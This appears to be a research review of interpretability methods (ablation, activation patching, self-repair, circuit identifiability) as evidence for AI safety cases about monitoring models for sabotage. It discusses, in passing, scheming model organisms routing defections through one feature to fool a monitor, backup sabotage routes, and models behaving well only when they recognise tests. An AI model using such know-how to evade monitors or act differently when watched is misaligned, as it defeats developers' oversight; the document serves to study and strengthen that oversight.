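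The person who proposed the two conditions doubted that any feature would meet them. The feature might also raise too many false alarms, and the model organisms might collude to mislead the developer by routing all their defections through one feature, though this seemed hard for models at that level. The same person thought there were probably better options for this threat, such as monitoring by another AI model.

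Even if the reply is entirely right, it supports a weaker claim than the one in the sketch. A monitor that catches 80% of attempts greatly reduces the risk, but the model would still be able to commit sabotage undetected. A developer with this evidence would do better to claim the 80% detection rate and argue separately that the remaining risk is acceptable. As another participant pointed out, the developer would also have to show that staff would recognise sabotage in flagged sessions and stop it before it did harm.

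The same participant objected to the number of model organisms. They guessed that after three successes, there would still be roughly a one-in-three chance that the monitor would fail completely on the deployed model. The guess is rough, but three successes rule out very little. A monitor that failed on a third of misaligned models would work on all three chosen at random about 30% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3). Model organisms also aren't a random sample of the misaligned models that ordinary training might produce.

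The steering experiment also drew criticism because a model represents other people's beliefs as well as its own, and researchers may find the two hard to separate. Even if they isolated a feature for "this sentence is true", activating it on a sentence such as "I am not being monitored" might not convince the model of such a complicated claim.

Grosse's assumption that models cannot manipulate their own activations is easier to check. One commenter suggested asking a model to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge as little as possible. Researchers could see whether larger and more capable models do this better.

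### How would developers find features that almost never activate?

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, raised a problem with finding the features to ablate. Methods such as sparse autoencoders generally learn only features that occur on some of their training inputs. By definition, a feature of high concern is almost never active in ordinary use, so ordinary data contain few or no examples of it, and the developer has to get them from somewhere else.

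Goldowsky-Dill considered several sources for the features. The developer could learn them from the model as it was before safety training and hope that they still apply afterwards. It could also record activations while the model reads transcripts of harmful behaviour that it didn't write. Prompting the model to behave badly probably isn't enough, because a model fit for release should refuse to do anything catastrophic even when instructed to. Steering the model into misbehaviour might work, but it is unclear how to apply features learned that way to the unsteered model.

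Features of medium concern are easier to learn because they also activate in harmless settings. For example, a model might lie while role-playing a shady car salesman or playing a party game that involves bluffing. A developer could learn a deception feature from those cases, but someone would have to test whether it also activates when the model falsely says that some code has no backdoor.

All these approaches depend on features learned in one setting carrying over to the model's own behaviour in deployment. Goldowsky-Dill thought developers could gather enough evidence to show that this was likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. Realistic model organisms would help. Researchers can already make models that misbehave because of poisoned training data, but a realistic schemer is much harder to build. They could also wait to catch a real schemer and study it, which Goldowsky-Dill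 called a risky game.

The sketch's side agreed that finding these features is an open problem and may be impossible. If no single feature indicates malign behaviour reliably enough, developers might use a circuit or a rule that combines features. For example, the monitor could raise an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active and features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not. The sketch's side took no position on where the model organisms should come from.

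Ignoring harmful-intent features whenever fiction features are also active would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would then miss sabotage by a model that treated its real plan as part of a story. Ablating the harmful-intent feature could still stop the sabotage in every model organism, so that experiment wouldn't reveal the problem. The developer would have to test the whole rule, including the exception for fiction.

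### The assumptions between experiment and claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists do. They distinguish validation from identification. A validation score, such as faithfulness, measures what happened when researchers intervened, while identification means explaining why that result singles out the proposed mechanism as the cause. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section devoted to such assumptions, and five treated a validation score as causal support without stating the assumptions separately.

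The first audit covered ten deliberately chosen papers, so its counts don't show how common the problem is. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which usually wouldn't reveal one. The reason for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these counts, and it is especially strong in a safety case, where the developer is supposed to justify each step. Four assumptions matter most when a developer uses an experiment on a model's internals to support a claim about the model's safety.

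The intervention has to isolate a cause. For activation patching, Lin and Liu say this requires that the patched components account for all the causal pathways and that the patch does not activate a dormant one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains how a patch can succeed by creating a route that the unmodified model doesn't use. Suppose one number in an activation is 1 on clean prompts and −1 on corrupted prompts, but no later layer uses it. A second number is 0 on both, although later layers would respond if it changed. Neither number explains why the model behaves differently on the two prompts. If researchers patch along the direction that points equally towards both numbers, the corrupted activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Later layers respond to the change in the second number, so the researchers appear to have found the mechanism. Ablation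 can also mislead, because some of the information may survive elsewhere or other components may make up for the loss.

The result also has to be stable. If an experiment supports a claim with mean ablation but not with resample ablation, or on one reasonable set of prompts but not another, the assessor needs to know which version is relevant to the claim and why. A developer who tries many versions and reports only the best one can make a weak result look strong. The metric also has to reflect the behaviour that the safety case is about.

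Researchers must also intervene on the right unit. An experiment on single neurons assumes that the relevant information is concentrated in a few of them. According to Lin and Liu, an experiment on features from a sparse autoencoder assumes that the method has recovered the model's own features rather than an arbitrary alternative set, that each feature stands for one concept and doesn't split into simpler ones, and that the set includes every feature that matters causally. An effect claim can hold even if the set lacks some features, but a necessity claim may not, because the model could use a missing feature to commit sabotage and the monitor couldn't watch for it.

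Finally, the finding has to hold for the deployed model and its real inputs. A model organism may produce its flaw by a simpler mechanism than a model that acquired the same flaw during ordinary training. Test prompts may also be shorter and more uniform than the conversations and tasks in deployment, some of which come from people trying to make the model misbehave. An effect claim limited to the tested model and prompts doesn't have to assume that the finding generalizes, but a safety case for deployment does. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sketches several safety-case arguments and notes that each depends on multiple assumptions, and that scientists have not agreed on what evidence would validate them.

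## Does an ablation show that a component is necessary?

The interpretability sketch for ASL-4 models treats certain features as necessary for sabotage, partly because deactivating them stops the harmful behaviour in model organisms. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour cannot occur without it, and sufficient if activating it is enough to produce the behaviour. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, neither property implies the other.

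Removing a component and observing how the model behaves without it gives only limited evidence that the component is necessary. The result comes from one set of prompts, and the ablation can change how the rest of the model works.

### What an intervention supports

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: whether two things occur together (association), what happens on average when someone changes one of them (intervention), and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different (counterfactual). *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to research on language models. Its main rule is that evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one.

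Researchers might find that the activations at some layer of a model predict whether it will refuse a harmful request. This is an association, and the layer may play no part in the refusal, because something earlier in the model could be driving both. If the researchers overwrite the activations and the model then refuses less often, they have evidence from an intervention. This shows that the edit changes the refusal rate on these prompts, but not that they have found the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that the result would hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's safety training). An example of a counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that worked.

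Ablation and patching measure the effect of an intervention, usually as an average. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened in each case. Suppose a model commits sabotage on 50 of 100 prompts, and on only 25 of those 50 after a component is ablated. The average effect is large, but the component may have been essential on half of the sabotage prompts and irrelevant on the other half.

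Researchers can run a network twice on the same prompt, with and without a component, whereas a doctor cannot give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. *The Hydra Effect* similarly notes that researchers know every parameter of the network, can read every value and can intervene as often as they like. It might therefore seem that they could close this gap by checking every prompt.

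The result of an ablation also depends on what researchers hold fixed. A later component can react to the ablation and produce the behaviour itself. If researchers prevent this by holding the later component at its normal value, the behaviour stops and the ablated component looks necessary, but if they let it react, the behaviour continues and the ablated component looks unnecessary. Both results are correct, but a developer who claims that a behaviour cannot occur without some component needs the test in which everything else is free to react.

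Published papers often blur these distinctions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half the claims could be read as stronger than the methods supported. For example, researchers wrote after patching experiments that a component "encodes" something, or that they had found "the" circuit. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable findings, and some of this wording may be mere convention. A safety case needs more exact wording because its reader has to decide whether each step follows.

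### Two components, two arrangements

When components A and B both feed into C, ablation has the same blind spot as noising. The results depend on whether either A or B is enough for the behaviour (an OR arrangement) or C needs both (an AND arrangement):

| Experiment | OR: either is enough | AND: both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A alone | Behaviour continues | Behaviour stops |
| Ablate A and B | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops |
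| Noising: corrupt A in a clean run | No change, so A looks irrelevant | Behaviour stops, so A looks important |
| Denoising: restore A in a corrupted run | Behaviour returns, so A looks important | No change, so A looks irrelevant |

Heimersheim and Nanda invent an example of an AND arrangement. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" because an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. Corrupting the head's output breaks the behaviour. Patching the head's original output into a run on two random words doesn't produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing.

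OR arrangements cause more trouble for a safety case. If A and B can each produce sabotage, ablating A alone changes nothing, just as if A had nothing to do with sabotage. A researcher who tests one component at a time would wrongly conclude that neither is involved. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising cannot recover a complete OR arrangement and denoising cannot recover a complete AND arrangement. Both methods can recover a third arrangement, in which the contributions of A and B add up. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss alternative ways of producing the same behavior.

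According to the same paper, the smallest perfectly faithful circuit includes every connection from each AND arrangement but only one from each OR arrangement, since one is enough to reproduce the behaviour. A developer who uses a small faithful circuit to choose which components to monitor could therefore leave out every backup.

Patching scores have a related problem. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show mathematically that the effect usually credited to one component also includes its interactions with other components, meaning how much its effect depends on their states. In the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, this hid some components and inflated the apparent importance of others. They also found that attempts to fix the problem by changing the estimator or the unit of analysis each fail in predictable ways.

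The direct solution is to ablate components in combination, but the number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. A set of 20 components has 1,048,576 subsets, and the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers could test all 10,296 pairs of heads, but they would miss any backup head that matters only after three others are ablated.

### A backup that single ablations miss

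GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit contains something close to an OR arrangement. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output. The logit difference between the right and wrong names fell only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together caused 1.9 times the sum of the damage from ablating each head alone.

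They also checked that the backups were responsible for the model's recovery. They ablated the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about twice the drop from the original ablation.

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in any test that examines single components of the intact model. They instead ablate each remaining head twice, once with the known components (the name movers) present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model and 50% for guessing.

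This method is the most practical answer so far to the problem of combinations, but researchers must know which components to remove first. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%. Across 12 tests covering four mechanisms, the ranking agreed only weakly with a separate measure of which heads did the repairing, with an average agreement of 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. A developer could use the method to find some backups, but failing to find any would be poor evidence that none exist.

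### Self-repair

Self-repair occurs when later components make up for one that researchers have ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied it in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is baseball.

McGrath and colleagues measured two effects of each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation also deprives later layers of information, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

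The later layers had changed in two ways. Some attention layers contributed more to the answer. For example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 increased the contribution of those in layer 20. Also, some late neuron layers, which normally push the top answer down, did so less when the answer had less support. In the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

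Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But Chinchilla 7B has backups too, and Google DeepMind trained it without dropout. So developers can't assume that a model lacks backups just because nobody trained it to have them.

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual recall is a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single attention heads in several families of models, on text similar to the models' training data. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models, a set of open models built for research. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair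 accounts for the other 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. For the same head, the model might recover almost none of what the ablation removed on one token and more than all of it on another. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

They found two mechanisms that contribute to self-repair. One is a side effect of normalization, in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before producing logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains. This may account for about 30% of self-repair without any other component taking over the head's role. The other mechanism involves neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution and cancel less when the head is gone. For one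 head they examined closely, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. A list of backups based on one set of prompts could therefore be wrong for another.

### Reaction or counterweight?

When one component is ablated, other components may not actually step in to replace it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the apparent backups were often already active and offsetting part of the ablated component's effect. Suppose one component raises an answer's score by 5 and a second responds by lowering it by 2. Removing the first also removes the second's response, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5, even though no backup has switched on.

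To distinguish the two explanations, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. They gradually varied the signal in those neurons from its normal value, through neutral, to the value it would have for the opposite answer. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should stay flat and then jump, while a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal.

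The relationships were mostly linear. Of 81 later components, 68 changed reliably with the signal, and 52 of those counteracted it. The relationship tended to be stronger where the model's weights connected the components more closely (rank correlation 0.73). In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern, and all seven counteracted the signal.

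This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least for true-or-false answers. Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one position in the text, and chose components whose outputs were easy to associate with words for truth or falsehood. If the pattern holds more widely, developers might be able to predict from an intact model how it will respond to an ablation. Both accounts have the same consequence for a necessity claim, though, because under either one the behaviour can survive the removal of a component that was helping to produce it.

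### Does self-repair shrink in larger models?

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the indirect-object task. The researchers removed attention heads that together contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. In the smallest model, the remaining components compensated for the entire loss, and the logit difference ended slightly above normal. In the largest, it remained about 0.38 below normal.

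Part of the reason is that the smaller model had more suppression that could weaken when other heads were removed. Heads that suppress the right answer reduced the logit difference by about 1.1 in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. But the largest model still had useful backups. In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed heads that contributed 0.85 to the logit difference, and it fell by only 0.58. When they also prevented the backups from responding, it fell by 0.88.

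This suggests that ablation may underestimate components less in larger models, but it's too early to rely on that. The prompts all came from a small set of templates, and size is not the only factor. In the second experiment, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters recovered about a third of its loss, while Chinchilla 7B recovered about 70% in its middle layers on factual prompts. The two studies ablated different things and measured different outputs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no reason to expect all models of a given size to have the same repair rate.

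### What self-repair means for a necessity claim

Self-repair is less of a problem when searching for important components. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head can lose most of its apparent importance and still stand out. A safety case that claims a behaviour cannot occur must meet a harder standard, because it must account for everything the model can still do after the ablation.

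Suppose a model favours sabotage over the safe alternative by a logit difference of 1, and one feature contributes 2 to that difference. Without self-repair, ablating the feature would leave the safe action ahead by 1. If the rest of the model makes up for 70% of the feature's contribution, the difference falls by only 0.6, and sabotage stays ahead by 0.4. The feature is therefore not necessary for the sabotage, even though it was a major cause.

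Reducing a behaviour is much easier than ruling it out. Even if the ablation leaves the safe action's logit 2 higher than sabotage's, a model choosing between only those two actions and sampling according to their probabilities would still choose sabotage about 12% of the time. A developer who runs each prompt once could easily miss this.

An ablation is better at refuting a necessity claim than at establishing one. If sabotage continues after the developer has fully removed a feature, the model can commit sabotage without it. If sabotage stops, no backup mechanism was strong enough to sustain it on the tested prompts. Another prompt might activate different neurons that can sustain sabotage, or make sabotage likely enough that removing the feature wouldn't stop it.

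A feature may still be useful for monitoring even if the model can sabotage after the feature is ablated. The deployed model hasn't had anything ablated, and its main route to sabotage may always activate the feature, with a backup route used only when the main one is blocked. The ablation shows only that the backup exists. To rely on the feature, the developer would need to study many cases of sabotage by the unablated model and show that it takes the main route.

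### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Explaining the whole mechanism could avoid these problems by revealing any alternative routes, but the usual tests may not single out one explanation. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense.

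The networks were small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check whether only the first is true or only the second is. An explanation has to specify both the method and the neurons that carry out each step.

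Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of a network with six hidden neurons that could compute XOR on their own. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, consistent with the neurons' actual values. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations of the network in total.

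They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate methods for computing XOR and searching for neurons that matched each method's steps. Neurons counted as a match only if copying their values between inputs, a form of activation patching, changed the output exactly as the method predicted. Both methods had perfect matches, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with methods. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't settle which one was correct either.

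The totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because a search of every possible circuit will include some that differ by only one or two connections. It is more troubling that two different methods passed the patching test. Méloux and colleagues accept that tiny networks trained on logic gates are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

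Later work suggests that interchangeable circuits still occur in at least moderately larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues found them in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. As a model grows, the number of possible circuits increases so quickly that some of them must produce nearly identical outputs. When the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, the small differences between these outputs don't change the answer.

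*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a more direct test on natural-language questions. In models from three families, the researchers tested every subset of the group of neurons that an experiment would normally report as responsible for an answer. Alternative sets of neurons were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The group was small enough to test exhaustively, but the test provides no evidence about neurons outside it.

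### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the practical reply that an explanation doesn't have to be the only correct one if it predicts the model's behaviour or lets people control it well enough for their purpose. Engineers use many models that leave out or misdescribe some of the underlying detail. On this view, a developer should state what the explanation is for and test whether it works for that purpose.

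Joshi and colleagues object that an explanation can work on the test prompts and fail on others. Two explanations may lead to the same predictions for every prompt researchers have tried but different predictions for a new one. Other studies have found that edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, and that classifiers trained on a model's activations can fail on unfamiliar kinds of text. If developers know which explanations their evidence has not ruled out, they can test the model on prompts where those explanations predict different results.

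A developer who claims that suppressing a feature reduces sabotage by 90% on a stated set of prompts can measure the reduction without knowing the full mechanism. A claim that the feature is necessary for sabotage is harder to support, because competing explanations of the mechanism may differ on whether the sabotage depends on that feature. If one circuit includes the feature and another reproduces the sabotage without it, the feature isn't necessary, however well the first circuit predicts the model's behaviour.

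### Necessary for what?

Even a necessary component may not do what its discoverers think it does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip whose workings engineers understand completely. Using a simulation that modelled every transistor, they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

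Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor running three video games. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 1,565 others could each be removed with no effect, and some of the rest stopped only one game. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, which one game happened to need and the others didn't. The finding would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

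The experiment had few of the problems that affect ablations of language models. The chip was deterministic, and the researchers could remove each part cleanly. The transistors they identified were necessary for the game to start, but the researchers learned very little about what those transistors were for.

A developer could make the same mistake with a feature that a model needs for sabotage. If ablating the feature stops the model from inserting security flaws into code, the feature might represent harmful intent, or something the model needs for any complicated programming. In the second case, a monitor based on the feature would raise alarms throughout ordinary work. Jonas and Kording suggest that their experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Similarly, a developer could ablate the feature while the model does harmless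 tasks of the same kind and difficulty, and see whether the model fails at those too.

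## How much do the results depend on how the experiment is run?

Even the weakest claim a developer might make, that a component affects a behaviour on certain inputs, depends on the experiment having measured the right thing. While auditing existing code for ablating attention heads, Huang (2026, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*) found that the code set the wrong numbers to zero. An attention layer computes a separate result for each head, then mixes these results to form its output. The code zeroed part of the output after the mixing, so it removed part of every head's contribution instead of one head's entire contribution.

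Huang compared this code with a corrected version in GPT-2 small, on a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the text. The two sets of measured effects were almost uncorrelated (0.06, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the two lists of the five most important attention heads had none in common. The faulty code still produced a ranking, so the error was easy to miss.

Developers can catch this kind of mistake with a test that checks which numbers an ablation changes. Other choices in the experiment have no single right answer and can change the result just as much.

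### Activations the model never produces

A replacement activation can disrupt the later layers even when each inserted number is normal on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric proof. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the model only produces activations within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) can occur, but patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from (0, 0) and never occurs. With enough patches, this happens for almost any shape the normal activations form. Grant and colleagues also found abnormal activations in practice with three common methods.

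These abnormal activations are often harmless, because the difference may have little effect on later layers. But measurements by Li and Janson suggest that the damage can be large. For the median component on the indirect-object task, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation and 18% as much as resample ablation. Li and Janson argue that the rest of the damage, about two thirds for a typical mean ablation, came from spoofing, meaning that the replacement activations gave later layers misleading information, rather than from the loss of the original activations.

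Spoofing makes a component look more important than it is, while self-repair makes it look less important. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

A patch can also produce the expected answer through a route that the unmodified model never uses. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to study how well researchers can detect when this happens. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could switch on when an intervention produced abnormal activity. Liu and Chen could turn the pathways off, so they knew which successful patches depended on them.

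On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two measures of how far the patched activation lies from normal ones, the obvious check, did worse than chance at identifying the patches that worked through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen's method instead forces each neuron in later layers back into the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

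The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges, though this check could have missed abnormal combinations of values within those ranges. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, at about 30% for one method on one task. That method trains a direction to produce the desired answer, and Liu and Chen had barred it from using the genuine direction. Trained interventions also tended to find the planted pathways. A developer who optimises an intervention until it works therefore has weaker evidence about the model's normal mechanism than one who copies an activation from another prompt.

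### Three published circuits, tested again

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit by ablation:

1. how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
2. whether to ablate a component's whole output, a single connection between two components, or a whole path from input to output
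3. what value to insert
4. whether to ablate at every token or only at certain positions
5. whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. They then retested three published circuits.

The first was the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which had kept 87% of the model's logit difference in its original test. That test ablated whole heads, although the circuit's discoverers had described it as a set of connections between heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose to well over 100%, meaning that the logit difference in favour of the right name was larger in the isolated circuit than in the full model. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation,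 and ablating at every token also lowered the score. The score was higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first, and it rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the means.

The circuit's score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 7, and the circuit's are 2 and 5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 3.5 / 4, or 88%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 200% and 71%, which average 136%. The original study used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second.

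The second circuit completes the documentation of a Python function in a small four-layer model. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, this circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation. Its discoverers had ablated whole heads, and a different choice might have made them trust the circuit more or less.

The third circuit helps Pythia 2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Under resample ablation, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The replacement activations came from prompts about athletes in a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a particular wrong answer. The original study was trying to find where the model recalls the fact, not the whole circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

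### Does each ablation ask a different question?

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, so two different scores for the same circuit need not conflict. They do not conclude that one kind of ablation is right. Zero ablation tests whether the indirect-object circuit can do everything the task requires, including recognising that the next word should be a name. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only whether the circuit picks the right one.

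Miller and colleagues use a tiny transformer compiled from a known program to show that the type of ablation can change which connections look necessary. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves that information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, but zero ablation removes the information and the model fails. Conmy and colleagues had used resample ablation to search for the circuit but zero ablation to define the correct circuit, and their search methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both and applied every method to connections, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

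This reply explains much of the disagreement between scores, but not all of it. Someone who calculates a mean from seven prompts instead of a hundred is asking the same question and getting a noisier answer. And a developer writing a safety case can't choose whichever question gives the best score, because the claim they are defending determines which question they need to answer.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises tests. The developer replaces the feature that represents being tested with its average over a set of test prompts. If the model recognises all of them as tests, that average still represents being tested, so the ablation removes almost nothing and the model will go on behaving well whether or not its good behaviour depends on the feature. An average over ordinary conversations from deployment would give a better test of the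 claim.

### Average scores and rare failures

The indirect-object circuit's score also varied widely between prompts, with some values in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

The prompts that matter most for a safety case are the ones where the model fails. Zhang and colleagues found that circuits for the indirect-object task reproduced nearly all of GPT-2 small's correct answers but usually not its errors. A shortage of errors for the search to learn from doesn't seem to fully explain this, because the same gap appeared on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model got 38% of the examples used in the search wrong. A circuit with 1% of that model's connections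 matched its answers on 80% of the questions the model got right and 54% of those it got wrong.

Part of the gap arises because models often choose their wrong answers by a narrow margin, so a small disturbance can change them. For Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80% of the correct answers and 55% of the errors. It reproduced only 47% of the correct answers that the model had chosen by similarly narrow margins to its errors, so narrow margins could account for the whole gap in this case. On the indirect-object task, a gap remained in every comparison.

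Raising the weight on errors to half the total during the search increased the share of errors that an ACDC circuit reproduced from 9% to 37%, but reduced its agreement with the model's correct answers from 99% to 91%.

Zhang and colleagues also traced what the hand-made indirect-object circuit had left out. Their extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. Many depended on the object in the sentence, such as the bone in "gave a bone to", which shouldn't affect who receives it. When the researchers replaced the information the added heads took from the object with the equivalent for "snack", the circuit gave the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. The published explanation doesn't mention the object. Similarly, a developer could have a good account of how a model normally refuses harmful requests and still not know that an irrelevant word can make it comply.

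### Does the same search find the same circuit twice?

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the choice of input words affects which circuit a search finds. In their task, a model reads six words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and has to produce the sixth. They used words from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, plus a mixture, and ran the search algorithm ACDC three times for each. Repeating this in five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

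The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, which gives 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlap was 0.37 for circuits from different frequency bands and only 0.39 for circuits from the same band, so most of the difference came from repeating the search. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words by different mechanisms.

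The connections that seemed specific to one band weren't specialised either. When the researchers added them to a core of connections that all the bands shared, the largest model's accuracy on other bands improved by 97% as much as on the band the connections came from. As a check, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules that used different components, and the same tests detected the difference.

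The circuits were not fully interchangeable, however. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common ones, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since searches on rarer words kept more connections. Whatever the reason, an assessor should be cautious if a developer wants to apply a circuit found on typical inputs to unusual ones.

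They also found that a common way of testing circuits makes them look better than they are. A search may select only a few of a component's outgoing connections, but many studies keep all of them when they test the circuit. In the largest model, keeping them all raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. They first patched every connection in GPT-2 small on each prompt separately. A connection's effect varied a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half the mean. When they estimated the effects with plain attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

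They then tested how much this variation changes the final circuit. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and reran the search on each, mainly with EAP-IG. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have that overlap if they shared 72. Generating new prompts or paraphrasing the old ones gave more stable circuits, with overlaps of about 0.8.

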